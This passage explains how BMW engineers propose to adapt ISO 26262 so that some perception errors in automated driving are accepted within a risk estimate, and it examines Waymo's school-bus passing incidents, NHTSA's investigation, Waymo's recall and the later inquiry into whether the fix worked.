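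For his stop-sign detector, such a report would cover fog with a haze above 0.5, where the selected model falls below the required score. The vehicle's engineers can then decide whether the car should slow down, rely on a map or hand over to the driver. This duty applies between development teams and does not require the manufacturer to notify an authority.

A single miss in thick fog gives the developers a reason to test the detector there, though it does not prove that the detector violates its limit in fog. If that limit were 5% of approaches, the zero-failure rule would require only about 60 independent approaches without a miss, so they could quickly check whether the detector meets it.

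### Whether engineers must resolve every error

Werling and colleagues regard the practice of resolving every identified error as the greatest obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving. The practice suits ordinary software, whose bugs engineers can usually remove, but it would prevent them from releasing any detector.

The alternative from BMW's engineers extends an exception that ISO 26262 already makes for hardware. Under that exception, engineers accept that chips fail at random, estimate how often, and use a fault tree to show that the resulting risk is low enough. The BMW team treats the limitations of perception similarly. It accepts a deviation from a requirement if the deviation is covered by one of the safety performance variables, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle, because the simulated accident rate then already includes it.

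How they treat an error therefore depends on its cause. Werling and colleagues list four possible causes of the same unnecessary braking:

| Cause of the braking | Treatment in BMW's framework |
|---|---|
| A programming bug, such as a reference to memory that does not exist | Prevent and correct it under ISO 26262 |
| A bit that flips in a chip | Keep the failure rate within the hardware limit |
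| A wrong classification by a trained model | Accept it if the risk estimate covers it |
| A remaining error in a position estimate | Accept it if the risk estimate covers it |

The braking alone is not enough to determine which row applies. The simulation may already include late detections, such as a radar detecting an obstacle at 12 m instead of the usual 60 m. But the simplified example leaves out lane estimation errors, so the engineers would have to correct such an error or add it to their model and recalculate the risk.

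The two approaches also conflict over redundancy. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between independent elements, so that two ASIL B elements can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. But each element must fulfil the original requirement by itself. A radar channel that sometimes misses an obstacle does not fulfil it, however good the vote among the sensors is. BMW's engineers therefore had to develop every channel to the original level, as if the other two gave no protection. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis instead, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind it.

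The older rule has the clear advantage of leaving little room for excuses. Under BMW's approach, the manufacturer decides whether an error is a fault to correct or a limitation to accept, and accepting it is cheaper. With a trained model, the difference is not always obvious. If a faulty labelling tool has marked some stop signs as advertisements, the detector's misses look like ordinary limitations, although someone could correct the cause. Werling and colleagues recognise this risk and have the training tools checked for errors too.

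The RISE study describes a reasonable middle course. When a test reveals an AI error, developers assess the risk, look for the root cause and then choose countermeasures, which can include changes to the requirements, the data or the model. They investigate every error they identify but don't necessarily eliminate it. BMW's argument justifies leaving an error in place only if engineers have investigated it and found no correctable fault, and the risk estimate includes errors of that kind.

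### Waymo and the school buses

American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to wait until the children are clear. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October.

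The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes or injuries. It also notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA concluded from this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before, though a manufacturer might cite the same figures to show how rare the error was.

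Austin ISD, a Texas school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one violation, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel times. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall.

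Austin's 1.5 violations a week amount to about one per 1.3 million miles driven by the whole fleet. But a car can make this error only when it meets a school bus. Waymo's safety chief said there were "thousands" of such encounters a week across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If there were 3,000, Austin's violations alone would amount to one in 2,000 encounters.

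Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The change affected a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, but engineers could no longer rely on that record once another part of the software had changed.

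The fault was also repeatable. Waymo linked only 12 police citations to it but reported that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles were affected, because they all ran the same software. Its engineers had found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. According to the filing, no collisions resulted and the cars could still detect people while passing a bus. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall.

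Waymo continued to point to its overall record. When it announced the recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). Even if both claims are true, they don't establish whether the system contained a specific defect that Waymo could correct, which is what NHTSA was investigating.

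The correction did not end the violations. Austin counted five after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, but the company was still installing the software until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. The installation delay cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and asked a human remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The violation looked like the earlier ones from outside, but a person made the decisive mistake, so correcting the original software fault could not have prevented it.

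In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

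Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been 30 violations in about 20 school weeks, so having none would be strong evidence of improvement. But citations miss some violations. By 20 November 2025, Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, while Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the original fault. NHTSA therefore needs the school districts' bus camera recordings as well as the citations to judge whether the cars now stop.
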